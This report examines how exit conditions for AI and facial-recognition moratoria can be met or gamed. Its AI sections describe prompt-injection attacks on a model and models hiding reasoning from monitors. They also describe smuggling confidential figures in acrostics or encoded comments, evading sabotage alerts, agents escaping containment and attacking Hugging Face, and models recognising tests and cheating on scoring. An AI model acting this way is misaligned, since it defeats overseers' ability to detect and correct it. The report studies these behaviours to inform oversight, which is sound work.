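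The number of attempts alone can change whether a system appears safe. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hid malicious instructions in material Astra was reading to try to make it act against its users. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. As an illustration, if each attempt independently had a 0.6% chance of success, a tester who made only one attempt would report a rate below 1%. An attacker would succeed about 9% of the time within 15 attempts and almost always within 1,000.

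Developers may be unable to prove that their most capable models lack dangerous abilities. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical future model whose developers could no longer rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe. They would then have to argue that the model would not use this ability, or that they would notice and stop any attempt to use it.

### Following the model's reasoning

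Noticing a problem depends on monitorability, which OpenAI wants to make the first criterion for going beyond a capability threshold. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that monitorability was lower in Astra than in Sol.

In the main tests of monitorability, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. The testers already know the answer. For example, they might slip a hint into a medical question and see whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed Astra's reply. The score depends on both the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones it clears, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every real case but be useless. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% gets 0.72, and one that flags everything gets zero.

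In OpenAI's tests, a monitor with access to only the model's written reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. A monitor with access to everything also generally did worse on Astra. The main cause was that Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing, before it acts. When Astra did reason at length, much of the gap closed.

A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but the improvement was not always reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled the same confidential figures out of a company, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully. Sol concealed the figures in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in encoded comments that stood out.

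Astra can also shape its written reasoning on request. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an instruction about how to reason, such as to avoid certain words or alternate capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Its written reasoning described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and it then gave the right answer. Nothing in that passage would show a monitor how the model had arrived at its answer.

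Astra could do this because the question needed little or no reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the steps of a hard problem inside unrelated text, so a task that requires written reasoning should still leave traces. But Astra can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. UK AISI's results suggest that the length of the tasks a model can do this way may have increased about tenfold.

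OpenAI also told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's own systems while doing a normal coding task. A specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all the successful sabotage. The production system sorts alerts by urgency, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest level, which pages the security team. Because OpenAI instructed Astra to evade detection in these tests, the results show what it could do, not that it tends to do it.

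OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that its alignment results were better than Sol's. That argument is weaker than it looks, because in the Codex simulation OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the model's written reasoning. A less monitorable model could receive fewer flags because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. Flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, so the two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor had been 47% as likely to catch misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. The monitor's detection rate probably didn't fall that far, and other tests, such as whether Astra attacked a forbidden target, support OpenAI's conclusion without relying on written reasoning. Still, the true improvement could be smaller than the drop in flags.

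A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will pass a monitorability test just because its predecessor did. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that Pachocki and several colleagues had signed a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says it will not accept further deterioration in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, and it has promised to explain its approach later.

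### Reading the model's internal activity

If models write down less of their reasoning, developers will have to look for it elsewhere. One option is interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. As a model runs, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations, and researchers try to find out what they represent. One practical tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish activations that accompany a certain behaviour from those that accompany ordinary work.

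OpenAI already uses such classifiers as an alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the classifiers check the model's activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

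To test its expanded monitoring, OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A breach in September provides better evidence because nobody planned it. When a model reached the live internet, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

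The replay was an easier test because OpenAI had studied the incident before it improved the system. Both results also come from the whole chain of probes, reviewing models, and people, so they do not show how much the probes contributed.

A probe finds patterns like those in its training examples. If it raises no alarm, the model may be behaving well, or it may be misbehaving in a way the engineers never thought to include in those examples. Making the probe more sensitive would help, but it would also raise more false alarms. Even one false alarm per million tokens means a thousand per billion, so a second layer has to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

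Interpretability would be much stronger evidence if researchers could show why a model behaves well, because they could then judge whether the same reasons would apply in untested situations. Alarms do not reveal those reasons. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring among several alternatives, and admits "real uncertainty" about whether they will preserve confidence in its monitoring as models improve.

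### Putting the evidence into a safety case

None of this evidence is sufficient alone, so a developer has to combine it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it down into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It also states the assumptions the argument depends on.

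Suppose a company wants to restart a training run after some of its agents escaped onto the internet. A very short safety case might look like this:

- **Main claim:** agents in this run will not cause serious harm outside the company's systems.
- **Containment:** they cannot reach the internet. The evidence is that other AI agents spent two weeks trying to get out and failed.
- **Monitoring:** if they do get out, staff will stop them within an hour. The evidence is that the monitors caught 90 of 100 staged escapes.
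- **Alignment:** they are unlikely to try. The evidence is a low rate of forbidden actions in tests built after training.
- **Assumptions:** the model in training will not become much better at hacking than the agents that attacked the system, and it cannot interfere with the monitors.

A reviewer can challenge specific claims in an argument laid out like this. For example, two weeks of attacks by last month's model may be weak evidence about a model that improves throughout the run, and the staged escapes may have been more obvious than real ones would be.

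The reviewer should also ask whether the layers could fail together. If containment fails in one run in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in 10, the company might multiply the two and claim that the risk of an undetected escape is 1 in 1,000. That is correct only if the failures are independent. An agent skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to hide from the monitors, so the risk could be close to 1 in 100. This worry is realistic because METR and Redwood found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.

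On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company does not yet ask for full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be made as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. A developer can document its safeguards thoroughly without arguing, as a safety case must, that they are sufficient.

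The guidelines specify some useful evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should store agents' records where nobody can alter them, repeatedly attack their own containment, and set up monitoring that can automatically pause a run. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and block further progress if this passes set thresholds. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since training might otherwise teach the model to write whatever pleases the grader. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a run could satisfy all of them and still produce a model that nobody has shown to be safe to release.

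By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This process is more structured than any of the company's earlier pauses, but the company still writes and judges its own safety cases.

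To check a safety claim, outsiders would need access to the evidence as well as the argument. For example, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that third parties cannot verify Pachocki's perplexity figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft's test on the same data helps with comparison but does not confirm OpenAI's scores.

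The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could do better, because they would have access similar to that of employees and could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would also need to agree on what to look for. In September OpenAI called for international standards that would include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports. Without such definitions, two evaluators could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

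### Measuring scientific consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence leaves the technical question to a consensus of scientists, so somebody would have to find out what scientists think.

The result of an expert survey would depend on who was asked. Alignment researchers know the problem best, but many of them entered the field because they were worried. Engineers at AI companies have seen the newest systems but may own shares in their employers. Machine-learning researchers at universities are more numerous and more independent, but most have never studied whether an advanced system would remain under control. Specialists outside AI, such as those in computer security or nuclear safety, also have relevant knowledge. A sensible survey would include all these groups and publish each group's answers separately, because an 85% majority would mean little if most alignment researchers were in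 the other 15%.

Low response rates could make even a large majority hard to interpret. Suppose an institute writes to 1,000 experts, 300 reply, and 240 of those say that superintelligence would be safe. The reported share would be 80%, but the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24%, if everyone who did not reply disagreed, to 94%, if they all agreed. The institute could narrow that range by following up with a random sample of those who did not reply.

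Signatures are even less useful for this purpose. The Statement had 32,214 when thezvi wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, soon after its launch, and the total has since passed 70,000. But a petition doesn't count the people who read it and declined to sign.

Experts can also agree on the facts and disagree about what counts as "safe". Two researchers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and one might call that acceptable while the other called it reckless. The dispute over the Statement was partly about this. Dean Ball, a critic, objected to a halt "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. thezvi, who signed, does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a risk reduced to a tolerable level. A survey should therefore ask experts for a probability of catastrophe,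 and a political body should set in advance the highest acceptable probability and the share of experts whose estimates must fall below it.

No value for that share is obviously right. A simple majority could leave almost half the experts in disagreement, which few people would call a broad consensus. Unanimity would let one expert with eccentric views block the decision forever. About 90% sounds reasonable, but a drafter would have to justify choosing it over 80% or 95%.

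A panel that examines the evidence and writes a joint report would avoid some of the problems of a survey, because its members have to explain their disagreements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio's leadership, is the closest existing precedent. It found that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. If experts agree that current tests are inadequate for today's systems, they are unlikely to agree soon that anyone has shown superintelligence to be safe.

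### Measuring public support

Polling the public is easier than polling experts, because anyone qualifies as a respondent and a random sample is enough. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, a result of 64% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The wording of the question can easily change the result by more than that.

Summaries of the Future of Life Institute's poll differ. Hardin reports that 64% wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement, while thezvi reports that 64% agreed with the Statement itself, which also requires public buy-in. Someone who trusts scientists to make the decision could support waiting for scientific agreement but reject the Statement. The 64% may also include people who agree that developers should wait for scientists but would oppose building superintelligence even after a scientific consensus.

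A large majority for waiting is evidence of support for a halt, but it does not establish how many people would support ending one. Pollsters would have to ask about that directly, perhaps by telling respondents what scientists had concluded, what benefits they expected and what risk remained, and then asking whether development should go ahead. Each part of that introduction could change the result, so supporters and opponents of the halt should agree on the text beforehand. They should also agree on how much support is enough and how long it must last, since opinion might shift after a single accident or medical breakthrough.

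They would also have to choose whose opinion counts. The institute polled Americans, but a loss of control over superintelligence would affect everyone. If each person in the world counted equally, China and India would make up more than a third of the total. If each country had to reach the threshold separately, a small state could keep the halt in place for all the others.

A vote would carry more authority than a poll, because voters know their answer has consequences and have some reason to inform themselves. OpenAI's September proposals also point towards such a decision. According to Business Today, the company wrote that whether to allow AI to improve itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". A parliament or a referendum could make that choice on a known date and by a known majority. This would settle whether the public had agreed, but the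 public might still not have understood what it was agreeing to.

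## How can each kind of condition be gamed?

A government that wants to use its cameras again, or a company that wants to resume training, has a reason to meet the wording of an exit condition while defeating its purpose. It can often do this without lying or breaking the law.

### Getting round a legal condition

The simplest way to game a legal condition is to pass a statute that authorises almost everything. If the moratorium lasts until there is "a law on facial recognition", the government meets the condition on the day the law takes effect, and the police may end up with more power than they had before the halt. Courts are the main defence, because human-rights law lets them examine how good a statute is as well as whether it exists. But someone has to bring a case, and the court may take years to decide it.

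An impact assessment is supposed to help a police force decide whether to use a system. If an officer writes it after the force has signed the contract, it will probably justify the purchase. The officer can define the aim so narrowly that no alternative achieves it, and can describe the effect on the public as minimal. An auditor who checks only that the form is complete will pass it. In the assessment at issue in *Bridges*, South Wales Police made a similar mistake, apparently in good faith, by assuming that they were not infringing anyone's privacy. A reviewer who can refuse the purchase is a better defence than one who can only comment on the form, provided the police do not appoint the reviewer.

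A government can also set up an oversight body but withhold the power, money or information it needs. A regulator that can order the cameras off will still achieve little if it has three staff or the police do not tell it what they are doing. Its independence depends on who appoints its head, whether a minister can dismiss that person, and who sets its budget.

Finally, the police can describe ordinary use as a trial. They need evidence of accuracy to end the moratorium, and could plausibly claim that they can get it only on the street. The South Wales trials lasted about two years. A real trial has a stated question, an end date and somebody outside the force to analyse the results. The National Physical Laboratory recruited volunteers for its test, so police can learn a good deal about accuracy without scanning people who never agreed to take part.

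### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament amended three laws to prohibit assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality, make attending a banned assembly a petty offence with a fine of up to €500, and let the police use facial recognition for every petty offence. The main target was Budapest Pride, the city's annual LGBT march. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska et al., 2025) reports that parliament passed the amendments within 24 hours and without public consultation.

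The police had gained this power gradually, according to Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025). A 2015 law allowed facial recognition in criminal investigations. In 2024 parliament extended it to petty offences punishable by imprisonment, and in 2025 to those punishable only by a fine, such as jaywalking. The police take a still image from their footage, and the system returns the five closest matches from a database of identity cards, passports and driving licences. Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026) notes that most Hungarians are in searchable state databases.

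Hungary's law shows how a government could game a legal condition for ending a moratorium, although Hungary was not trying to end one. The country has a published statute and a data protection authority, so it would meet an exit condition that required only those two things. The police may request a comparison only after opening formal proceedings, but this limits them less than it appears to, because in practice they can open proceedings on the spot, without a judge's approval and against any number of people.

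The more detailed UN conditions would have caught some of this, because they require the authorities to publish how accurate the software is and who supplied it. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked for the software's name and accuracy rate, the authorities refused. Police bodies replied that they collect no statistics on wrongful identifications. The union complained to the data protection authority in July 2025.

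The right to a remedy is also weaker than it looks. People can appeal against a fine, but after 30 days the state can collect it as a tax even if the appeal is pending.

Governments can also game a legal condition by disputing what its terms cover. The EU's AI Act bans the police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions for cases such as serious crimes. A government could argue that the Hungarian system is not "real-time", because it analyses still images, and that petty offences are not "criminal offences". Simon and colleagues reject both arguments. They cite official guidelines that count identification as real-time unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left the scene. They also cite an EU ruling that whether an offence is criminal depends partly on its nature and its penalty. Their argument is persuasive, but no court had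 interpreted the ban when they made it.

Hungary's courts offered little protection. Parliament had also changed the constitution so that a child's right to "moral development" overrides every other right except the right to life. According to the three rights groups, this lets the state restrict the other rights without any test of necessity or proportionality. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, upheld the police ban on the Pride march in the city of Pécs. A court can test the quality of a law only against a higher law, and a government with a large enough majority can rewrite the national constitution.

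A national parliament can't control the EU's Court of Justice, but the court was slow to rule against Hungary. The Pride ban rested on a 2021 law that restricted content about homosexuality, and the European Commission sued Hungary over that law in 2022. Washington Blade's *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped* (2026) reports that the court ruled against the law in April 2026, days after voters had removed Viktor Orbán's government.

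More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June 2025 despite the ban. The police fined none of them for taking part, so the marchers had no fine to challenge in court. Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Qubit that the cameras had already sent the message that the police could identify anyone who attended. A law can therefore deter people for years before a judge has to consider it.

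A government may be slow to give up a broad power even if it has no wish to use it. Hungary's new government allowed Pride to go ahead in 2026. In October parliament voted 139 to 59 to repeal the 2021 anti-LGBT+ restrictions, according to ČT24's *Maďarský parlament zrušil právní ustanovení namířená proti LGBT+*. But those restrictions were in the child protection act. The police get their facial recognition powers from other statutes, and Szabó said in September that the government had not changed those powers.

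### The British police database

British police also use facial recognition to compare images, such as those from crime scenes, with custody photographs in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, an investigative newsroom, reported that police chiefs had learned in 2024 that the search was biased against women and ethnic minorities. The chiefs raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

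The higher threshold had reportedly cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, or 420 fewer searches with a lead in every 1,000. A lead here is a face that the software rates as similar. If most of the missing leads pointed to the wrong people, the police lost little and many innocent people were better off. The police would have needed to know how many of the 420 leads were correct before deciding that the loss was too great.

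No one had to falsify a test or change a law to do this. If the exit condition were "no discriminatory impact", a government could test the software at the higher threshold, publish the result, end the moratorium and then lower the threshold. To prevent this, the condition should apply to the threshold in use, and the police should have to report any change to a regulator that can reverse it. The Information Commissioner's Office complained in December 2025 that nobody had told it about the bias, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in independent tests.

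### Training to the test

Developers can game technical conditions in a similar way. Suppose a model might misbehave in 1,000 kinds of situation, and a safety test covers 50 of them. The developer trains the model on those 50 until it behaves well in all of them. The model now gets a perfect score, but it may behave as before in the other 950. Developers can do this with good intentions, because they also make models safer by correcting each failure they discover.

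Repeated testing can produce a clean record without any improvement at all. A model that fails on 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tasks without a failure. If a developer tests ten such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one has a clean record is:

1 − (1 − 0.37)^10 ≈ 0.99

The developer can then submit that version with an accurate report of its test. The report would mislead a reviewer only because it omits the other nine results.

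Testers can make safety tests harder to game by writing new ones after training has finished and keeping them secret. Developers should also have to register each test before they run it and report every result. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute are well placed to keep tests secret and do not depend on company fees. But they need companies to cooperate, and their government may want the country's AI companies to succeed.

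Governments also need time and staff to assess models. An executive order from President Trump asks frontier companies to let the US government examine new models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives them. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, argues in The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* that assessing the models so quickly would take massive public-sector expertise, which governments still have to build. Until then, they will have to rely heavily on what the companies tell them.

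### Choosing the evaluator

A company that selects its own evaluator can avoid the strict ones. Even an honest evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it wants the company to invite it back.

Embedded evaluators are the most developed response to this problem so far. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models.

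Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's criteria for a good evaluator: the expertise to notice when a test has failed, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. The evaluator METR nearly meets the last criterion. Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can require it to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. Evaluators with less access have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval.

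These terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaking trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, but the information a rival would most want may also be what a reader needs to judge a risk. METR published its first findings under the new arrangement on 5 November. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) relied partly on unpublished evidence and did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

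Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank cannot choose its examiner or send one away, while METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, said independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided" and "company-controlled" until companies made their commitments firm and public.

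A law that requires audits may still let companies choose their auditors. Anthropic's June 2026 legislative framework would require each large developer to hire at least one independent evaluator, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. The evaluator would have less reason to please the company if a public agency assigned it and paid it from a fee charged to the developer.

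Illinois's bill SB 315, which Anthropic supported, uses outside audits. How much these audits achieve depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety plan, the developer can pass easily by writing a vague plan, and thezvi suspects that companies would do so. He points out that Anthropic produced a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and describes this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". An auditor therefore needs to be independent of the company and to use a standard that the company did not write.

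### Exempting safety work

Most proposals for a halt let safety research continue, and they have to, because the exit condition can't be met without it. But the same research can make models more capable. Suppose an engineer uses a new model to build a tool that finds errors in another model's reasoning. The company can use the tool both to catch deception and to train the next model to reason better.

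Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research exempts safety work, and the company decides what qualifies. It could therefore avoid the wait by labelling capabilities research as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody has committed to checking the 14 days or publishing a log of the jobs that used the model. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether work is aimed at safety. The evaluator would need that log, and would have to consider what a project produced as well as what its researchers intended. The longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose has the same exemption, so every frontier developer could avoid it in the same way.

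The newsletter also complains that outsiders cannot audit Anthropic's pretraining delay, and notes that the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. METR's staff have access to internal systems, so they might be able to confirm when pretraining starts. But they could not determine whether the company had done enough during the delay, because Anthropic has never specified what would count as enough.

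### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

A company can also change the condition itself. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *has anthropic already made the externally legible* (2024), quotes the announcement and asks whether Anthropic had made those commitments. One reply pointed to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023.

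The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger safeguards. If a model became too capable for the safeguards at its level, Anthropic would pause training until it had strengthened them.

Anthropic revised the policy several times. The first version required new evaluations at least every three months, and a version from October 2024 extended this to six. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under the third level, the company narrowed that level's security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. A company that cannot meet a standard in time may have good reasons to change it, but outsiders will find it hard to distinguish those reasons from convenience.

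Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, the old rule required Anthropic to stop training once AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses and relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

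Anthropic's main reason was competition. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might build the same systems a few months later, and Anthropic would have less influence over how they did it. A board member also objected that the old rule was too rigid, comparing it to tying the company to the mast. Probably no developer can reach certainty, which would make it an unreasonable standard.

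Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had already argued for treating the early policies as drafts. Rigorous standards could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough commitments, find out what goes wrong and improve them. On this view, a revision is a good sign, and critics should ask how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they had left open.

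Critics thought Anthropic had let its promise to pause lapse once it became hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without a binary trigger, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. One weakness in the competition argument is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, since a company with a large lead loses little by waiting. By June 2026 Anthropic was offering to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

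Anthropic dropped the promise but still made decisions that set it back against rivals. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its lead as a result. But customers, rivals and governments can't plan around decisions the company makes case by case. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei also presents the latest measures as experiments. Anthropic could therefore end them without breaking a commitment.

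Karnofsky is right that early standards will need revision, but the company held to the standard was also the one revising it. It could have kept the benefits of revision by having someone else approve any change that weakened the policy.

### A regulator that can stop training

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed giving that role to the government. Qualified third parties would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and protect it against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

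A power to block releases doesn't cover the many things a company can do with a model it never releases. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in November Amodei extended the proposal to training and internal use. The regulator could also stop a model that had reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. A qualified agency would set those levels, so a company could no longer change them. Amodei did not specify what the levels should be.

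Anthropic had recently proposed something much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress became public in October. It would allow only the Commerce Department to seek a halt. The department would have to persuade a federal judge that the danger was imminent and that the model could cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Imminent danger is hard to prove for a model still in training, because nobody has fully measured its abilities. The judge would be independent of both the company and the government, but might have to refuse a halt until it was almost too late.

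Companies can also avoid a regulator by staying outside its remit. The June framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company could train at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use better algorithms to compensate for the lower compute. Anthropic proposes reviewing these criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing them with measures of capability.

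The agency would also have to resist political pressure. A government that wanted to win a race with China could appoint a head who set the thresholds high. One that disliked a company could find reasons to keep its model on hold. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published reasons and a right of appeal to a court would help with both problems. Public testing capacity also matters, because a regulator that depends on the developer for evidence may have the legal power to stop training but too little information to use it.

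### When the tested system affects the result

Frontier models can behave differently when they detect a test, so a developer who is honest throughout can still get a misleading result. Statutes and facial recognition software don't have this problem. A statute's wording stays the same whether or not a judge is reading it, and the software works the same way when an inspector is present, although police officers may behave better.

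Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs that a model knew it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one of OpenAI's training runs. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic's model remarked on the test or refused to continue in about 13% of cases. The true rate of awareness may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

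To investigate, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Test awareness therefore explained only part of the improvement in its scores. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made ethical considerations more prominent to the model, and found no sign of intent to deceive.

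Even this harmless explanation is a problem for an exit condition. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 4% of cases. If it recognises half the tests, its measured failure rate is 2%. If its successor recognises 90% of them, the rate falls to 0.4%. The successor looks five times safer, but it misbehaves just as often in ordinary use.

OpenAI's guidelines for training would block further progress if models recognised tests too often. The rule is sensible, but a developer could satisfy it by training a model not to mention that it has noticed a test. Evaluators would do better to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, and to check the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did. Both checks require more access than companies usually give outsiders.

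Models can also cheat on tests of ability, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

To see how the choice can matter so much, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of about the same length. It completes 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 30.

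| How testers score the cheating | Successes | Runs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Left out | 40 | 70 | 57% |
| As successes | 70 | 100 | 70% |

If testers count cheating as failure, the model succeeds less than half the time, so its time horizon is shorter than these tasks. Under the other two methods it is longer. None of the methods is obviously right. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task properly, or it may have found an easier way to a high score. Finding the flaw also takes some skill that may itself be dangerous.

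If a treaty halted development at 40 hours, Sol would be well under the limit by one count, 11.3 hours, and well over it by the other two. The developer would prefer the lowest count. Drafters can remove that choice by setting the scoring method before anyone knows the results. They could also treat frequent cheating as a reason to withhold a pass, whatever the score, because exploiting flaws in a test is some evidence about a model's alignment.

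### Raising the bar

People who want a halt to continue can game its exit condition too. They can add a new criterion once a developer has met the existing one, or insist on a reading that nobody could satisfy. Whaling countries accuse their opponents of doing this with the moratorium on commercial whaling. With AI, an opponent of lifting a moratorium could demand proof that facial recognition "cannot" violate human rights, or treat a handful of dissenting scientists as evidence that there is no broad consensus.

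People who want a moratorium to continue can also prevent anyone from meeting the condition for lifting it. A legislature might require independent oversight and then refuse to fund it. A treaty might require a long record of alignment research while its limits on training rule out the experiments that researchers need. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could simply use its veto.

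People can add new demands in good faith. Testers writing a safety standard in 2023 would have had little reason to ask how often a model recognises a test, but leaving that question out today would be careless. Campaigners can also consistently demand accurate facial recognition while arguing, as INCLO does, that accurate facial recognition threatens anonymity, provided they make clear from the start that accuracy will not be enough. Anyone adding a criterion should be able to name the new evidence or the harm that the old criteria missed. If they can't, they are probably using the criterion to defend a permanent ban.

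Drafters could require a reason and a special majority for any change to the criteria, whether it loosens or tightens them. Such a rule would have made it harder for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and it would make it harder for opponents of lifting the moratorium to keep adding conditions. It would also slow down fixing a defective test. A regulator could suspend the test for a few months while the full body decides whether to replace it.

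The decision should also have a deadline. Once a developer or police force submits its evidence, the judge could have six months to accept it or explain which criterion remains unmet and what evidence would satisfy it. The halt would continue in the meantime, so delay would not help the applicant. Opponents could still win, but they would have to give reasons that a court or the public could examine.

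## What happened to earlier moratoria that had exit conditions?

Governments and scientists have written exit conditions into moratoria since at least the 1970s, so there is some record of how people have applied them. The six moratoria below covered whaling, nuclear power, two kinds of biological research, and facial recognition in Virginia and Italy. Three ended, although the US government later reimposed one in a broader form. The other three are still in force.

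### Commercial whaling

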